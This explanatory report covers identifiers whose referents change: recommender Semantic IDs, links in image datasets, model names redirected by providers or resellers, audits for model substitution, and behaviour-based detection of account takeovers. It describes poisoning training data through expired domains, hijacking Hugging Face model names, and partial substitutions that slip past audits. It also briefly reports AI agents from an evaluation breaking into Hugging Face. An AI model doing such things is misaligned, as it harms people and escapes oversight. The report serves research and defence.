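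The difference was larger for random hashing than for separate rows, and Semantic IDs roughly matched separate rows. People's behaviour may also have changed in two days, but all three models had the same data, so this doesn't explain why hashing did worse. The team attributes this to training on new ads, which overwrote what the shared rows had held for old ones. Consistent with this, training on 20 days of data instead of four improved the Semantic ID model by 0.23% and the hashing model by 0.18%.

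Hashing also treats identical ads differently. If an advertiser uploads an exact copy of an ad, the copy gets a new number and probably a different row, so the model may predict a 2% chance of a click for one and 3% for the other. The team divided the gap between the two predictions by their average, which gives 40% in this example. Adding six Semantic ID features to Meta's production model reduced the average gap by 43%.

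Adding Semantic IDs to several of Meta's ads models improved the company's main online measure by 0.15%, which the team considers significant for such a heavily optimised system. But the models already had many other features, and Semantic IDs also bring in information about an ad's text, images and video. The online result therefore doesn't show how much of the gain comes from more stable rows.

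### What a Semantic ID gives up

A Semantic ID refers to a kind of ad, and its meaning is stable because kinds of ad last longer than individual ads. However, the model can no longer store everything about an individual ad. If a clinic filed its notes under "men over 60 with heart disease", a reassigned phone number wouldn't corrupt the notes, but the clinic couldn't record that one of those men is allergic to penicillin.

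The most popular ads show a small version of this. They have enough data to fill a row of their own. They are also the only group in the table for which Semantic IDs did slightly worse than both alternatives, although the differences are well below Meta's threshold. *Better Generalization with Semantic IDs* (2024) reported that simply replacing item numbers with embeddings of their content can reduce a recommender's quality, because the model becomes less able to memorise individual items. Ding, Guo and colleagues compared the two approaches and found that Semantic IDs do better when a model has to generalise to sequences of items that it hasn't seen.

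People can also respond differently to similar content. In another online experiment at Meta, the team randomly replaced some recommended ads with others whose codes began the same way, and measured the resulting loss in clicks. The loss was smaller when more of the code had to match, so an ad that shares only the first part of a code is a fairly rough substitute.

This matters more if the row holds something closer to trust. A dishonest seller who copies the look of a successful shoe ad would get much of its code, and with it a favourable prediction that the seller hasn't earned. The two ads would have similar codes even though the difference between them matters to a buyer. That may be acceptable for predicting clicks, since people may well click on the copy, but a system that decides which sellers to trust would also need an identifier for the seller.

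### Updating the codes without breaking the model

Some newer recommenders use Semantic IDs as their whole vocabulary and produce the next item's code one part at a time, much as a language model produces words. Many also base the codes partly on which items people buy or watch together, and these combinations change. *Drift-Aware Continual Tokenization for Generative Recommendation* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LED light strings, which people usually buy with floor lamps and tents, but with Christmas trees in December.

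This is concept drift, because the lights are the same product all year. Recomputing the codes in response can cause a referent swap inside the model. If code 14 changes from standing for camping equipment to standing for Christmas decorations, the recommender still associates 14 with everything it learned about camping.

When Feng and colleagues simply continued training the model that assigns codes to items, using Amazon data about tools, 99.99% of items had at least one part of their code change. A recommender that had learned only the old codes then included the right item in its top ten suggestions 0.7% of the time, compared with 2.8% when the items kept their outdated codes.

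Training the recommender on the new codes repaired the damage, raising the figure to 3.5%. Feng and colleagues got 4.1% by changing fewer codes. Their method estimates which items have drifted most, lets those move freely, and holds the others near their old positions. It changes the later parts of a code only if the first part has changed. At one setting, about 30% of items got a new code.

Baikalov, Bagautdinov and Muravyov (2026), in *Mitigating Collaborative Semantic ID Staleness in Generative Retrieval*, let all the codes change, then rename them. For each position in the code, their method counts how many items have each combination of old and new number. If most items with the new number 7 used to have 212, it renames 7 to 212. It never gives two new numbers the same old name. The recommender then finds roughly the same items under 212 as before.

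They tested this by training a recommender on older data, then updating it with newer data under each approach. The table shows how often the items people went on to choose were among the recommender's 500 candidates.

| Data | Old codes | New codes | New codes, renamed | New codes, recommender retrained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | 16.5% | 15.7% | 17.6% | 19.9% |
| Music | 11.2% | 11.0% | 11.7% | 11.3% |
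| Short videos | 35.1% | 39.5% | 40.4% | 39.1% |

Without renaming, fresh codes did worse than stale ones on two of the three datasets, even though the recommender had some training on the fresh codes. Renaming made them do better than stale codes on all three. On the short-video dataset, updating the recommender took about an eighth of the computing needed to retrain it from scratch. That saving comes from continuing with the old recommender. Renaming makes the updated recommender more accurate and adds almost no computing.

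Renaming can't fully preserve the old meanings, though. If the items under 212 split into two groups, only one group can keep the number, and the other has to take one that used to mean something else. OpenAlex had the same problem when it split author profiles. This limit on renaming may explain why retraining from scratch was still clearly better for beauty products, but Baikalov and colleagues don't test that. They suggest that the best approach may depend on how a particular market changes.

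In *From a Static Multi-Level Small Semantic Codebook ...* (2026), Xie, Ku and colleagues at the Chinese video company Kuaishou penalise code changes in proportion to how often people see the item, so a popular video needs a larger benefit to change code than a rarely watched one. Each code also has a second part, computed from the item's permanent key, that stays the same through every update. The first part represents the kind of video, and the second helps distinguish it from others of that kind, which recovers some of what a purely semantic code loses.

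On a public dataset, updating the codes this way put 1.4% to 2.7% more of the right videos in the top ten than leaving them fixed. In a five-day test on 2.5% of Kuaishou's traffic, the two-part code raised the company's main measure of consumption by 0.792%. That test compared it with a longer code, so most of the gain could have come from the shorter format.

### Training data behind web links

A model can also learn from the wrong referent before anyone assigns that referent a row or a code. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and whoever trains a model downloads the pictures, perhaps years after the builders made the list. The address is the proxy, the picture is the referent, and the caption describes the picture that was there when the builders collected it. If the website's domain expires, its next owner can put a different picture at the same address.

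Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how many of these domains were for sale. They found that in 2022, $60 would have bought enough of them to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. They also found no sign that anyone was already exploiting expired domains in this way.

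If a buyer replaced 40,000 pictures at random, a model would probably learn little from them. But the captions are public, so the buyer could choose the few hundred that mention a particular person or product and pair each with the same misleading picture. The download would work normally, and the captions would look as reliable as when the builders checked them.

Domains often expire and change owners, so both the share for sale and its price could be quite different today. Dataset builders can avoid the problem by distributing the pictures instead of links, or make changes detectable by publishing a digital fingerprint of each picture with its link. Neither step changes a model that has already trained on a replaced picture.

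The pictures can also change without an attack, for instance when a shop reuses a web address for a new product photo. Two teams that download the pictures from the same list a year apart may therefore train on different data, even though both can accurately report the same dataset name.

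## Does a test result or approval still apply when the model or tool behind a name changes?

Researchers record safety evaluations under a model's name, companies buy access to the model by that name, and programmers write the name into their software. They all use the name to stand for the model, but whoever controls the name can usually change which model it refers to. Suppose a clinic tests a model on questions about medication and approves it, and the provider later answers the clinic's requests with a smaller model under the same name. The approval then describes a model that the clinic no longer uses, and nothing alerts the clinic to the change because the replies arrive in the same format as before.

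Unlike with a phone number, it is often unclear when the referent of a model's name has changed, because a provider can retrain the model slightly, store its weights at lower numerical precision or add instructions that users never see. Whether an approval still applies depends mainly on whether the change could alter the result of the test it was based on.

### Models at re-registered names

Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, identifies each model by its author's account name and the model's name, as in "AIOrg/Translator_v1". Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that anyone could register the name of a deleted account and publish a different model under the old full name, as with abandoned GitHub projects.

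If an author deletes their account, downloads fail until someone else registers the name. If the author first transfers the model to another account, for instance after a company takeover, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so downloads continue to work. If someone else then registers the old account name and publishes a model under the model's old full name, Hugging Face delivers that model instead, and users never see a failed download.

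Google and Microsoft let their cloud customers run Hugging Face models from a catalogue. In Google's catalogue, a green check mark meant that Google had verified that a model would run on its service, but the mark was tied to the model's name rather than to the particular model Google had checked. Saraf and Balassiano found models that still had the check mark although their authors' accounts no longer existed. They registered one of these account names and uploaded their own model, which gave them access to the isolated environment where Google's service ran it. A similar demonstration on Microsoft's service gave them initial access to a user's cloud environment.

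The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names anyone could register. They describe no actual attack on these projects.

Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue daily for models whose authors have disappeared and stops customers from deploying them. A scan that looks only for missing authors could miss a model if someone registered the author's old name before the next scan, and Saraf and Balassiano don't say whether Google also checks for new owners. When they published in September 2025, after discussing the problem with all three companies, they wrote that the risk still existed. Google's scan doesn't protect projects that download models directly from Hugging Face, but those projects can protect themselves by requesting a fixed version of the model.

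### Names whose model changes by design

A program that requests a Hugging Face model by name alone gets the latest version. Commercial providers offer similar aliases, often with "latest" in the name, which they move to each new release. Users of such a name have accepted that the model will change, but a test result recorded under it applies only to the version available on the day of the test.

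More specific names can also be redirected to different models. On 29 January 2026 Together AI, which sells access to open models, redirected the name Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model twice the size. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found the redirection in the company's public changelog, but a program that requested the old name would presumably have received normal-looking replies from the new model.

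Providers may also *quantise* a model, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits to save money. This changes some of its replies. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined nine companies offering Meta's Llama models and found that only two disclosed any optimisation that alters replies.

A name can also refer to several systems at once. Chauvin and colleagues mention infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that degraded Claude's replies in 2025. The bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak, and nobody detected them for weeks. In the mixture equation this is sharing, because one name refers to both working and faulty servers. At that rate, a tester who asked five questions would have had about a 42% chance of never reaching a faulty server.

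A test result for a model may not apply when the model is accessed through a reseller. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models from companies such as OpenAI and Google, and found 187 research papers that had used them. They tested three of these services in detail. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through each reseller. In one test with disguised harmful requests, the model's harmfulness score was 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers, so a safety researcher who used a reseller would have underestimated how readily Google's model gives harmful answers.

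Zhang and colleagues also used *fingerprinting*, which compares a service's replies with those of known models. Of 24 endpoints (each a model offered by a particular provider), 11 most closely resembled a different model from the one advertised. The services sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash matched that model at all three resellers, although one match was unusually poor. The official medical result therefore didn't apply to the resellers' services even when fingerprinting supported the advertised name.

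A test can also fail to reveal a substitution. One reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model. The two models score almost the same on graduate-level science questions (44.6% and 42.9%) but differ on competition mathematics (14.4% and 3.3%), so a buyer who checked only the science score would probably not have noticed the substitution.

### Comparing two sets of replies

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks to see how its behaviour had changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes that this method takes thousands of queries and that the versions were publicly identified as different. Gao and colleagues developed a test that uses fewer queries to check whether two supposedly identical endpoints are in fact the same.

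An auditor sends the same prompts to both endpoints several times, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Let $k$ be the number of positions at which two replies to a prompt have the same character. For endpoints A and B, the test calculates

$$D = \overline{k}(A,A) + \overline{k}(B,B) - 2\,\overline{k}(A,B)$$

Each of the first two terms is the average similarity of two replies from the same endpoint, and $\overline{k}(A,B)$ is the average similarity of one reply from each. In a simplified case, suppose every reply is "yes" or "no" and a match counts as 1. If A answers "yes" 80% of the time and B 50% of the time, two replies from A match 68% of the time, two from B match 50% of the time, and one from each match 50% of the time. *D* is then 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50, or 0.18. If the endpoints were identical, *D* would be zero, apart from chance variation.

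To see whether chance could explain the result, the auditor can pool all the replies, split them at random into two groups, and calculate *D* again. The auditor repeats this many times and concludes that the endpoints differ if the original *D* is larger than, say, 95% of the random ones.

With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test had a median *power* (chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against changes such as quantisation. It was much less likely to detect that a model was stored with 16 bits per number instead of 32, a change that Gao and colleagues treated as acceptable when they audited 31 Llama endpoints in the summer of 2024. They flagged 11 of the endpoints, and each audit cost less than a dollar. One flagged endpoint, at Perplexity, differed from Meta's original model about as much as the original differs from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

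The auditor needs a trustworthy sample of the model's replies for comparison. Anyone with suitable hardware can generate one from an open model such as Llama, but for a closed model the auditor has to use the developer's own service or replies saved earlier. The clinic could save a few hundred replies on the day it approves a model.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a later method that needs only one reply per prompt from the provider, which it compares with many replies from a trusted copy of the model. The prompts look like ordinary traffic, so that a dishonest provider can't recognise the audit and send those requests to the real model. *DiFR* (2025) argues for a stricter check in which the provider's model and the trusted copy use the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. Their replies should then be nearly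 identical, but the auditor has to know the provider's seed.

### Missed substitutions and false accusations

Zhang and colleagues tried Gao's test on endpoints whose real model they knew. It missed 18.7% of substitutions and wrongly flagged endpoints that served the model they named 4.7% of the time.

The test does much worse if a provider substitutes another model for only a share of requests. If that share is ρ, the average reply moves only a fraction ρ of the way towards the substitute. *D* is a squared distance, so it falls to ρ² of its value under full substitution. When ρ is 10%, *D* in the example falls from 0.18 to 0.0018, which is hard to distinguish from chance differences.

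*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, confirms this weakness. In its experiments, each test was first adjusted to tolerate the different settings that honest providers use. With 200 requests, Gao's test and the rank-based test then never detected a 10% substitution. API-TAIL's own method looks for individual odd replies. It calculates how surprising each reply would be if it came from the advertised model, corrects for settings that affect all the replies, and counts the replies that are still far from typical.

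The method detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and request settings. It wrongly flagged endpoints serving the claimed model at most 6.9% of the time. In one case it failed completely, even with 400 requests. The substitute there was the previous release of the same model, running on the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. When a different company ran that older release, the method caught it 69% of the time with 200 requests, so its success can depend on who hosts the substitute.

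Honest providers can also be falsely accused, because many add hidden instructions, called a *system prompt*, to each request. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (*AgentProv*, 2026) changed only the system prompt of five small models and counted how many each test reported as a different model.

| Test | A single space | A short sentence | A customer-service prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' test | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 10 of 15 |
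| Rank-based test | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 8 of 15 |
| AgentProv | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 15 |

AgentProv gives a model a task and several equivalent tools, such as three different calendars, and records which one the model picks, ignoring the wording of its replies. With 20 tasks and 50 attempts at each, it distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models. Like Gao's test, it relies on a squared distance, and it missed a provider that answered half of the requests for GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini.

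Wang and colleagues count every alarm in the table as false because the model was the same. That is the right standard for accusing a provider of fraud, but a hidden instruction could still change how the same model answers the clinic's question about medication. The clinic would do better to treat an alarm as a reason to repeat its own medication test than as evidence of a swap.

### Has the model changed since the test?

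A clinic that has approved a model mainly needs to know when to test it again. A model calculates the probabilities of the possible choices for each word or part of a word it writes, and some providers report the highest ones. In a 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for over four months and looked for lasting shifts in these probabilities as a sign that the model had changed. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, these hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint.

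They found 37 suspected changes in a combined 42.8 years of monitoring, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes occurred at that constant rate, the chance of at least one within a year of the clinic's test would be

$$1 - e^{-0.86} \approx 0.58$$

The actual rate varies widely across endpoints. All 37 changes occurred at 29 endpoints, and OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none. The method also works only where providers report probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, 23% of working endpoints did.

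No provider confirmed any of the changes. Two didn't reply to the researchers, and two declined to give details, although one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. Some changes may be trivial. One seems to have affected only how the provider converted the model's output into text.

In a 2026 study, Chauvin and colleagues used a method that doesn't need reported probabilities. They looked for prompts for which a model is almost evenly split between two first words, because even a tiny change to the model can then make it produce the same word every time. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight, including Together AI's redirected Mistral model. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, though the estimate comes from a short period and a different set of endpoints.

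Neither method shows what changed or whether it matters for medication questions. But either could run every day and alert the clinic to repeat a more expensive test.

### Tools that change after approval

An AI agent can use outside tools, such as a calendar or a database, and the software that runs the agent often asks the user to approve each tool first. The agent uses a tool's description to decide when to call it, and the tool's code determines what the call does. The tool's developer can change either one after the user has approved the tool.

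Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, reads its list of tools from a file that a team can share along with its code. Each entry has a name and a command that starts the tool. Cursor used to tie a user's approval to the entry's name, so anyone who could edit the shared file could replace the command after it was approved, and Cursor would run the new one without requiring new approval. The security company Check Point reported this vulnerability (CVE-2025-54136) in 2025, and since version 1.3 Cursor has required approval again when an entry changes.

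The approval now covers the text of the entry, which is safer, but it doesn't cover the tool itself. If the entry contains the address of someone else's server, the server's owner can change what the tool does without changing the address.

### What should an AI system's ID refer to?

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each running instance of an AI system, roughly one user's chat session. The paper compares this ID to the tail number of an individual aircraft. The ID would include or link to information that could be about that instance, its user, one version of the system or all versions. A hotel that receives a booking from an agent could then look up complaints about that session and safety tests of the model version behind it.

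An ID for the version alone would not be enough, because two sessions with the same model can behave differently, for example if a user has given one of them harmful instructions or an attacker has hijacked it. But a new instance has no test results of its own, so a safety evaluation has to refer to a version. Permission to spend a customer's money should probably refer to an instance, so that it doesn't extend to every other session with the same model. The provider's name is useful mainly for knowing whom to contact when something goes wrong.

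The provider could digitally sign each ID so that others can't forge it. Chan and colleagues also consider an attacker who attaches a genuine ID to a different instance, and suggest linking the ID to the instance's output. But a signature proves only who issued the ID. A provider that secretly sent a tenth of its requests to a cheaper model could attach the same valid version number to every reply, so the recipient still has to trust the provider or test the model.

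An agent's operator may also attach no ID. In July 2026, agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which had no standard way to tell from the attack traffic that OpenAI was responsible. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace such agents. An investigator puts distinctive text, such as an invented reference code, where the agent will read it. Companies that host AI models then search their logs for that text within a short period, and a match identifies the session and the customer's account.

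Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection when the operator isn't trying to hide. If the operator rewrites incoming text to remove any codes in it, the method instead uses features of the text that the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of topic and tone. The method can't trace an agent whose operator runs the model on their own hardware.

The account also identifies a person only indirectly. Shadow APIs use the reseller's credentials to reach the official model, so the search would lead to the reseller, who would then have to identify the customer. Of the 17 such services that Zhang and colleagues found, 15 belonged to individuals who did not clearly identify themselves.

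## Can a swap be detected from behaviour alone?

An auditor can check for a swapped model by sending the same prompts every day and comparing the replies, but a clinic can't test its patients that way. It has to rely on their ordinary behaviour, such as when they log in, how they type and which messages they answer. Some of this usually changes when another person takes over a phone number or an account. But one person's habits also change over time, so a detector has to distinguish a swap from this kind of concept drift.

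### The same person or a new one?

Suppose a patient used to type at 60 words a minute in the clinic's app, and the latest messages come in at 50. Either the patient has slowed down, or someone new is typing. A *likelihood ratio* compares how probable the new behaviour is under the two explanations. Its logarithm is

$$\Lambda = \log \frac{\int p(x \mid \theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta}{\int p(x \mid \theta)\,q_\Delta(\theta \mid \theta_{\text{old}})\,d\theta}$$

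In this formula, *x* is the new behaviour and θ is a person's habits. The function π describes how habits vary across the population that a new owner would come from, and $q_\Delta$ describes what the old owner's habits are likely to be after a time Δ. A positive result favours a new owner, and a negative one favours the old owner.

Suppose typing speeds in the population average 40 words a minute with a standard deviation of 15, while the old owner's profile shows a speed of 60 and drift since then has a standard deviation of 5. If both distributions are bell-shaped, a speed of 50 is about twice as probable for a new person as for the old owner, but a speed of 70 is three times as probable for the old owner. A test that measured only distance from the old profile would treat the two speeds alike, because it would ignore how much more common 50 is than 70 in the population.

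Forensic scientists have the same problem when they ask whether two samples came from one source. In *Taking account of typicality in calculation of likelihood ratios* (2025), Morrison argues that they must consider both how similar a sample is to the known sample and how typical it is of the population, and should stop using methods that measure only similarity. His earlier simulations, in *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (2016), showed that scores based on similarity alone were inadequate.

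The time since the last observation matters too. If the patient hasn't used the app for two years, the standard deviation of the drift could plausibly be 15 words a minute. A speed of 50 is then equally probable under both explanations, so it provides no evidence either way.

A detector with regular data on someone can also use how suddenly their behaviour changes. A swap can alter every habit between one login and the next, whereas drift usually passes through intermediate values. *Misleading Repurposing on Twitter* (2020) describes accounts that gained followers under one identity and then changed their whole profile at once, often after a sale. But one person's behaviour can change abruptly too, for example after they break a wrist or buy a new phone.

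*Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change* (Lau and Tay, 2019) presents a statistical test for a similar problem in machines. A motor's vibration changes when it goes from idle to active, which is harmless, and when a bearing fails. The test keeps comparing explanations that include a failure with the best explanation that doesn't. In simulations, it did better than a two-step method that first decides which kind of change has happened and, if it was harmless, starts watching for a failure from there. The two-step method did worse because any mistake at the first step carries over to the second.

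A swap detector could do the same, with drift as the harmless change. But drift is harder to describe, because a patient's habits can change in many ways and at any speed, while Lau and Tay's motor has two known activity levels.

Some websites already use part of this idea to catch stolen passwords. *Pump Up Password Security!* (Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2022) studies a risk score that Google, Amazon and LinkedIn probably use in some form. For each feature of a login, such as the browser or network address, the score divides the feature's frequency among all users by its frequency in this user's history. It then multiplies these ratios together. If 30% of all logins come from a certain browser but only 5% of this user's do, the browser multiplies the risk by six. The score accounts for how typical a feature is among all users but doesn't model drift in one user's behaviour, so a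 user who switches to a popular new browser looks like an intruder until their history includes enough logins from it.

### Adding up weak evidence

One login rarely settles the question, so a detector has to combine many. The standard method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which comes from industrial quality control. It keeps a score that starts at zero and changes with each observation:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)}\right)$$

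Here $f_0$ gives the probability of the observation $x_t$ if the old owner is still present, and $f_1$ gives it for a new person. The detector raises an alarm when the score $S_t$ exceeds a threshold. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that the added term is negative on average before the change and positive after it. The score therefore stays near zero while the old owner is present and climbs once somebody else takes over.

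Suppose the old owner logs in at night 10% of the time and people in general do so 40% of the time. A night login adds log(0.4/0.1), or 1.39, to the score. A daytime login adds log(0.6/0.9), or −0.41. After a swap to a typical new person, the average gain per login is

$$\text{KL}(f_1 \,\|\, f_0) = 0.4 \times 1.39 - 0.6 \times 0.41 \approx 0.31$$

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data can distinguish the two distributions. Its unit is the *nat* when the logarithms are natural.

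The threshold depends on how many false alarms the clinic can accept. Let γ be the average number of logins before a false alarm when no swap occurs. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, explain that a threshold of log γ keeps this average at γ or more, and that no method with the same false-alarm limit has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. The delay is approximately

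$$\frac{\log \gamma}{\text{KL}(f_1 \,\|\, f_0)}$$

If γ is 10,000 logins, the threshold is 9.2 and the delay is 9.2/0.31, or about 30 logins. Seven night logins in a row would also raise the alarm.

Thirty logins take a month for someone who logs in daily and seven months for someone who logs in weekly, and during that time the new person may read whatever the account contains. The method is useless for a dentist whose patients log in once a year, because 30 logins would take 30 years.

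The calculation also assumes a typical new owner, but the population average of 40% can include night-shift workers and people who never log in after dark. If the new owner logs in at night less than about 23% of the time, the score falls on average, and the detector will probably treat them as the old owner indefinitely. If the old owner takes a night job, CUSUM with $f_0$ fixed at their old habits falsely signals a swap, so $f_0$ has to allow for drift.

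Tracking more kinds of behaviour shortens the delay in detecting a swap. Three habits, each as informative as night logins, would reduce it to about 10 logins if they varied independently. Habits often change together, though, since a night job also changes where someone logs in and which device they use. Adding up such evidence as if it were independent would exaggerate its strength, as happens when software matches the records of a father and son.

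Perera, Fierrez and Patel (2020), in *Quickest Intruder Detection for Multiple User Active Authentication*, measured how much this kind of accumulation helps on phones that check the user's face. They joined video clips of enrolled users to clips of intruders and took one image every three seconds. On the harder of two datasets, with one enrolled user and a 2% chance of a false detection before the intrusion, their method needed 5.6 images on average to detect the intruder, compared with 73 for a method that judged each image separately.

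The method also works when several people may use the phone, because it raises the score only when the face doesn't resemble any enrolled user's. With seven enrolled users, the delay rose to 7.8 images. But faces are far more distinctive than login times, and a service that has only a phone number has no image of the person holding the phone.

### Why most alarms are false

At the 4% a year estimated for US phone numbers, the chance that a given number changes hands in a given week is about 0.08%. Suppose a detector catches 95% of swaps in the week they happen and raises a false alarm for 1% of unchanged numbers each week. If the clinic had 100,000 patients, one week would look like this:

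| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New person | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Same person | 999 | 98,921 | 99,920 |

Only 76 of the 1,075 alarms, or about 7%, would be right. If the clinic caught every swap, 80 of 1,079 alarms would be right, which is still about 7%. To make half the alarms right, the clinic would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.08%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) also concludes that the false-alarm rate limits a detector's performance, in that case for computer break-ins.

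Real base rates can be much lower than this. Wiefling and colleagues analysed a year of logins at Telenor, a Norwegian telecoms company, whose security team had identified 87 account takeovers among 12.5 million successful logins. A system that flagged one login in a thousand would have flagged 12,500, and even if it had caught every known takeover, these would have made up only 0.7% of the flagged logins.

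The clinic could wait for a second alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every signal is too expensive. Each alarm multiplies the odds of a swap by 95 (95% divided by 1%), so two alarms in consecutive weeks would raise the probability to about 88% if false alarms in different weeks were unrelated. But a patient who has started working nights will probably trigger an alarm every week, so repeated alarms are strong evidence of a lasting change and much weaker evidence of a new person.

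Evidence from outside the patient's behaviour can help more. Suppose the clinic's texts to a number failed for several weeks and then began arriving again, and that one in five such numbers has a new owner. An alarm would then raise the probability of a new owner from 20% to 96%.

### Why a general drift monitor misses swaps

Companies that run machine-learning models often use drift detectors to find out when a model needs retraining. DDM, the Drift Detection Method, follows the model's error rate and raises an alarm when the rate increases significantly. ADWIN, another widely used detector, compares the model's performance in different time windows, according to *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024).

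These detectors usually monitor all of a model's predictions together. Suppose the clinic's model wrongly predicts 10% of replies from its usual patients and 50% of replies from numbers that have changed hands. If 0.08% of numbers change hands in a week, the overall error rate rises by about 0.03 percentage points. With 100,000 predictions a week, chance typically moves the measured rate by about 0.1 percentage points. Swaps also occur at a fairly steady rate, so there may never be a sudden rise to detect.

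Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*, tested DDM and three related drift detection methods on artificial loan applications in which the rules changed for only one group of applicants. All four methods detected the change almost perfectly when the group made up at least about 10% of the data, but none worked satisfactorily for much smaller groups. In one example where the group made up 2% of the data, the model's accuracy fell to zero within the group but by only about 2% overall.

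Monitoring smaller groups separately can solve that problem if their members have something in common, such as age or income. But people whose numbers have been reassigned may have nothing else in common. The clinic would then need a detector for every number, and even a very low false-alarm rate would produce many false alarms. With a million logins a day and, on average, one false alarm per 10,000 logins, there would be about 100 false alarms a day.

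*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) presents a method for monitoring many data streams at once that is meant to limit the share of reported changes that are false. In the clinic's case, that share is 93%. Chen and Li (2019), in *Compound Sequential Change-point Detection in Parallel Data Streams*, instead limit the share of streams still in use that have already changed. For the clinic, this would be the proportion of stale numbers among those it still trusts, which seems closer to what it cares about. But their procedure permanently stops using a stream once it detects a change, so a clinic that did this would lose contact with real patients unless it had a way to restore numbers dropped by mistake.

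### How well do typing, touch and gait identify people?

The best evidence on recognising people by behaviour comes from *continuous authentication*, in which a device keeps checking its user's identity after login. Researchers often report an *equal error rate*, the error rate at the setting where a system rejects the real user as often as it accepts an impostor.

*Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (Parkinson, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured drift in typing directly. In the study, 85 people typed 40 passwords, four times each, in weekly sessions over eight weeks. The researchers built a profile of each person from up to five sessions, then compared it with later typing by the same person and by others entering the same password. They tested four methods on people whose typing was not in the training data.

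The best method's equal error rate rose from 14.6% in the week of the last enrolment session to 25.5% seven weeks later, and the worst method's rose from 27.2% to 37.1%. Across all four methods, the chance of a wrong decision increased by about 1.7 percentage points a week. When the researchers allowed only 1% of impostors through, the methods rejected 80% to 95% of genuine attempts.

More training might improve the two neural networks, which the researchers trained on a single consumer-grade graphics card, but the two simpler methods also got worse over time. Seven weeks is short compared with the years a clinic may keep a phone number. Parkinson and colleagues contrast their results with a study of more than 15,000 people's fingerprints, which found minimal deterioration over up to 12 years.

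Dibya, Minar and colleagues (2026) report lower error rates in *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication*. Their system had an equal error rate of 3.77% for passwords, in a dataset of 133 people, and 10.05% for ordinary typing, in a dataset of 75. The two studies' password figures come from different data and test procedures, so they don't show which system is better. Dibya and colleagues also found that typing speed changed significantly for two-thirds of the password users over 110 days.

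At one setting, their test on ordinary typing caught 95% of impostors and wrongly rejected about 16.5% of the real user's samples. The table shows what a single alarm would mean if 0.08% of users were new.

| Test | New people caught | Same people flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic's imagined detector | 95% | 1% | 7% |
| Ordinary typing (Dibya and colleagues) | 95% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
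| Passwords after seven weeks (Parkinson and colleagues' best method) | 74.5% | 25.5% | 0.2% |

The typing test results are based on short samples, and a week of use would supply many of them. CUSUM could combine these into a much better detector, so the last column is too pessimistic for a busy account. It is about right for a patient who types a password once and then doesn't log in again for two months.

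Recognising people by touch or walking gives similar or better results. *FingerSlid* (2025), which identifies people by the vibrations as a finger slides over a screen, recognised legitimate users 95.9% of the time on a phone and 93.1% on a smartwatch, so it would still reject 4% to 7% of genuine attempts. *Prayer-Gait-Auth* (2026), a study of movement sensors in phones, cites two recent systems that recognise people by their walk with accuracies of 94.3% and 98.5%. It also mentions studies that tested users on different days, which matter most here because a test within one day leaves out nearly all drift.

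The likelihood ratio also requires knowing how behaviour varies among everyone who might take over, and many studies are too small to estimate that. Qiao, Zhai and Wang (2025), in *Contrastive Learning for Continuous Touch-Based Authentication*, trained a model to judge whether two touch gestures came from the same person. The dataset they collected for it covers 29 people. A model trained on a group this small may do worse if the new owner is much older than its members or has a tremor.

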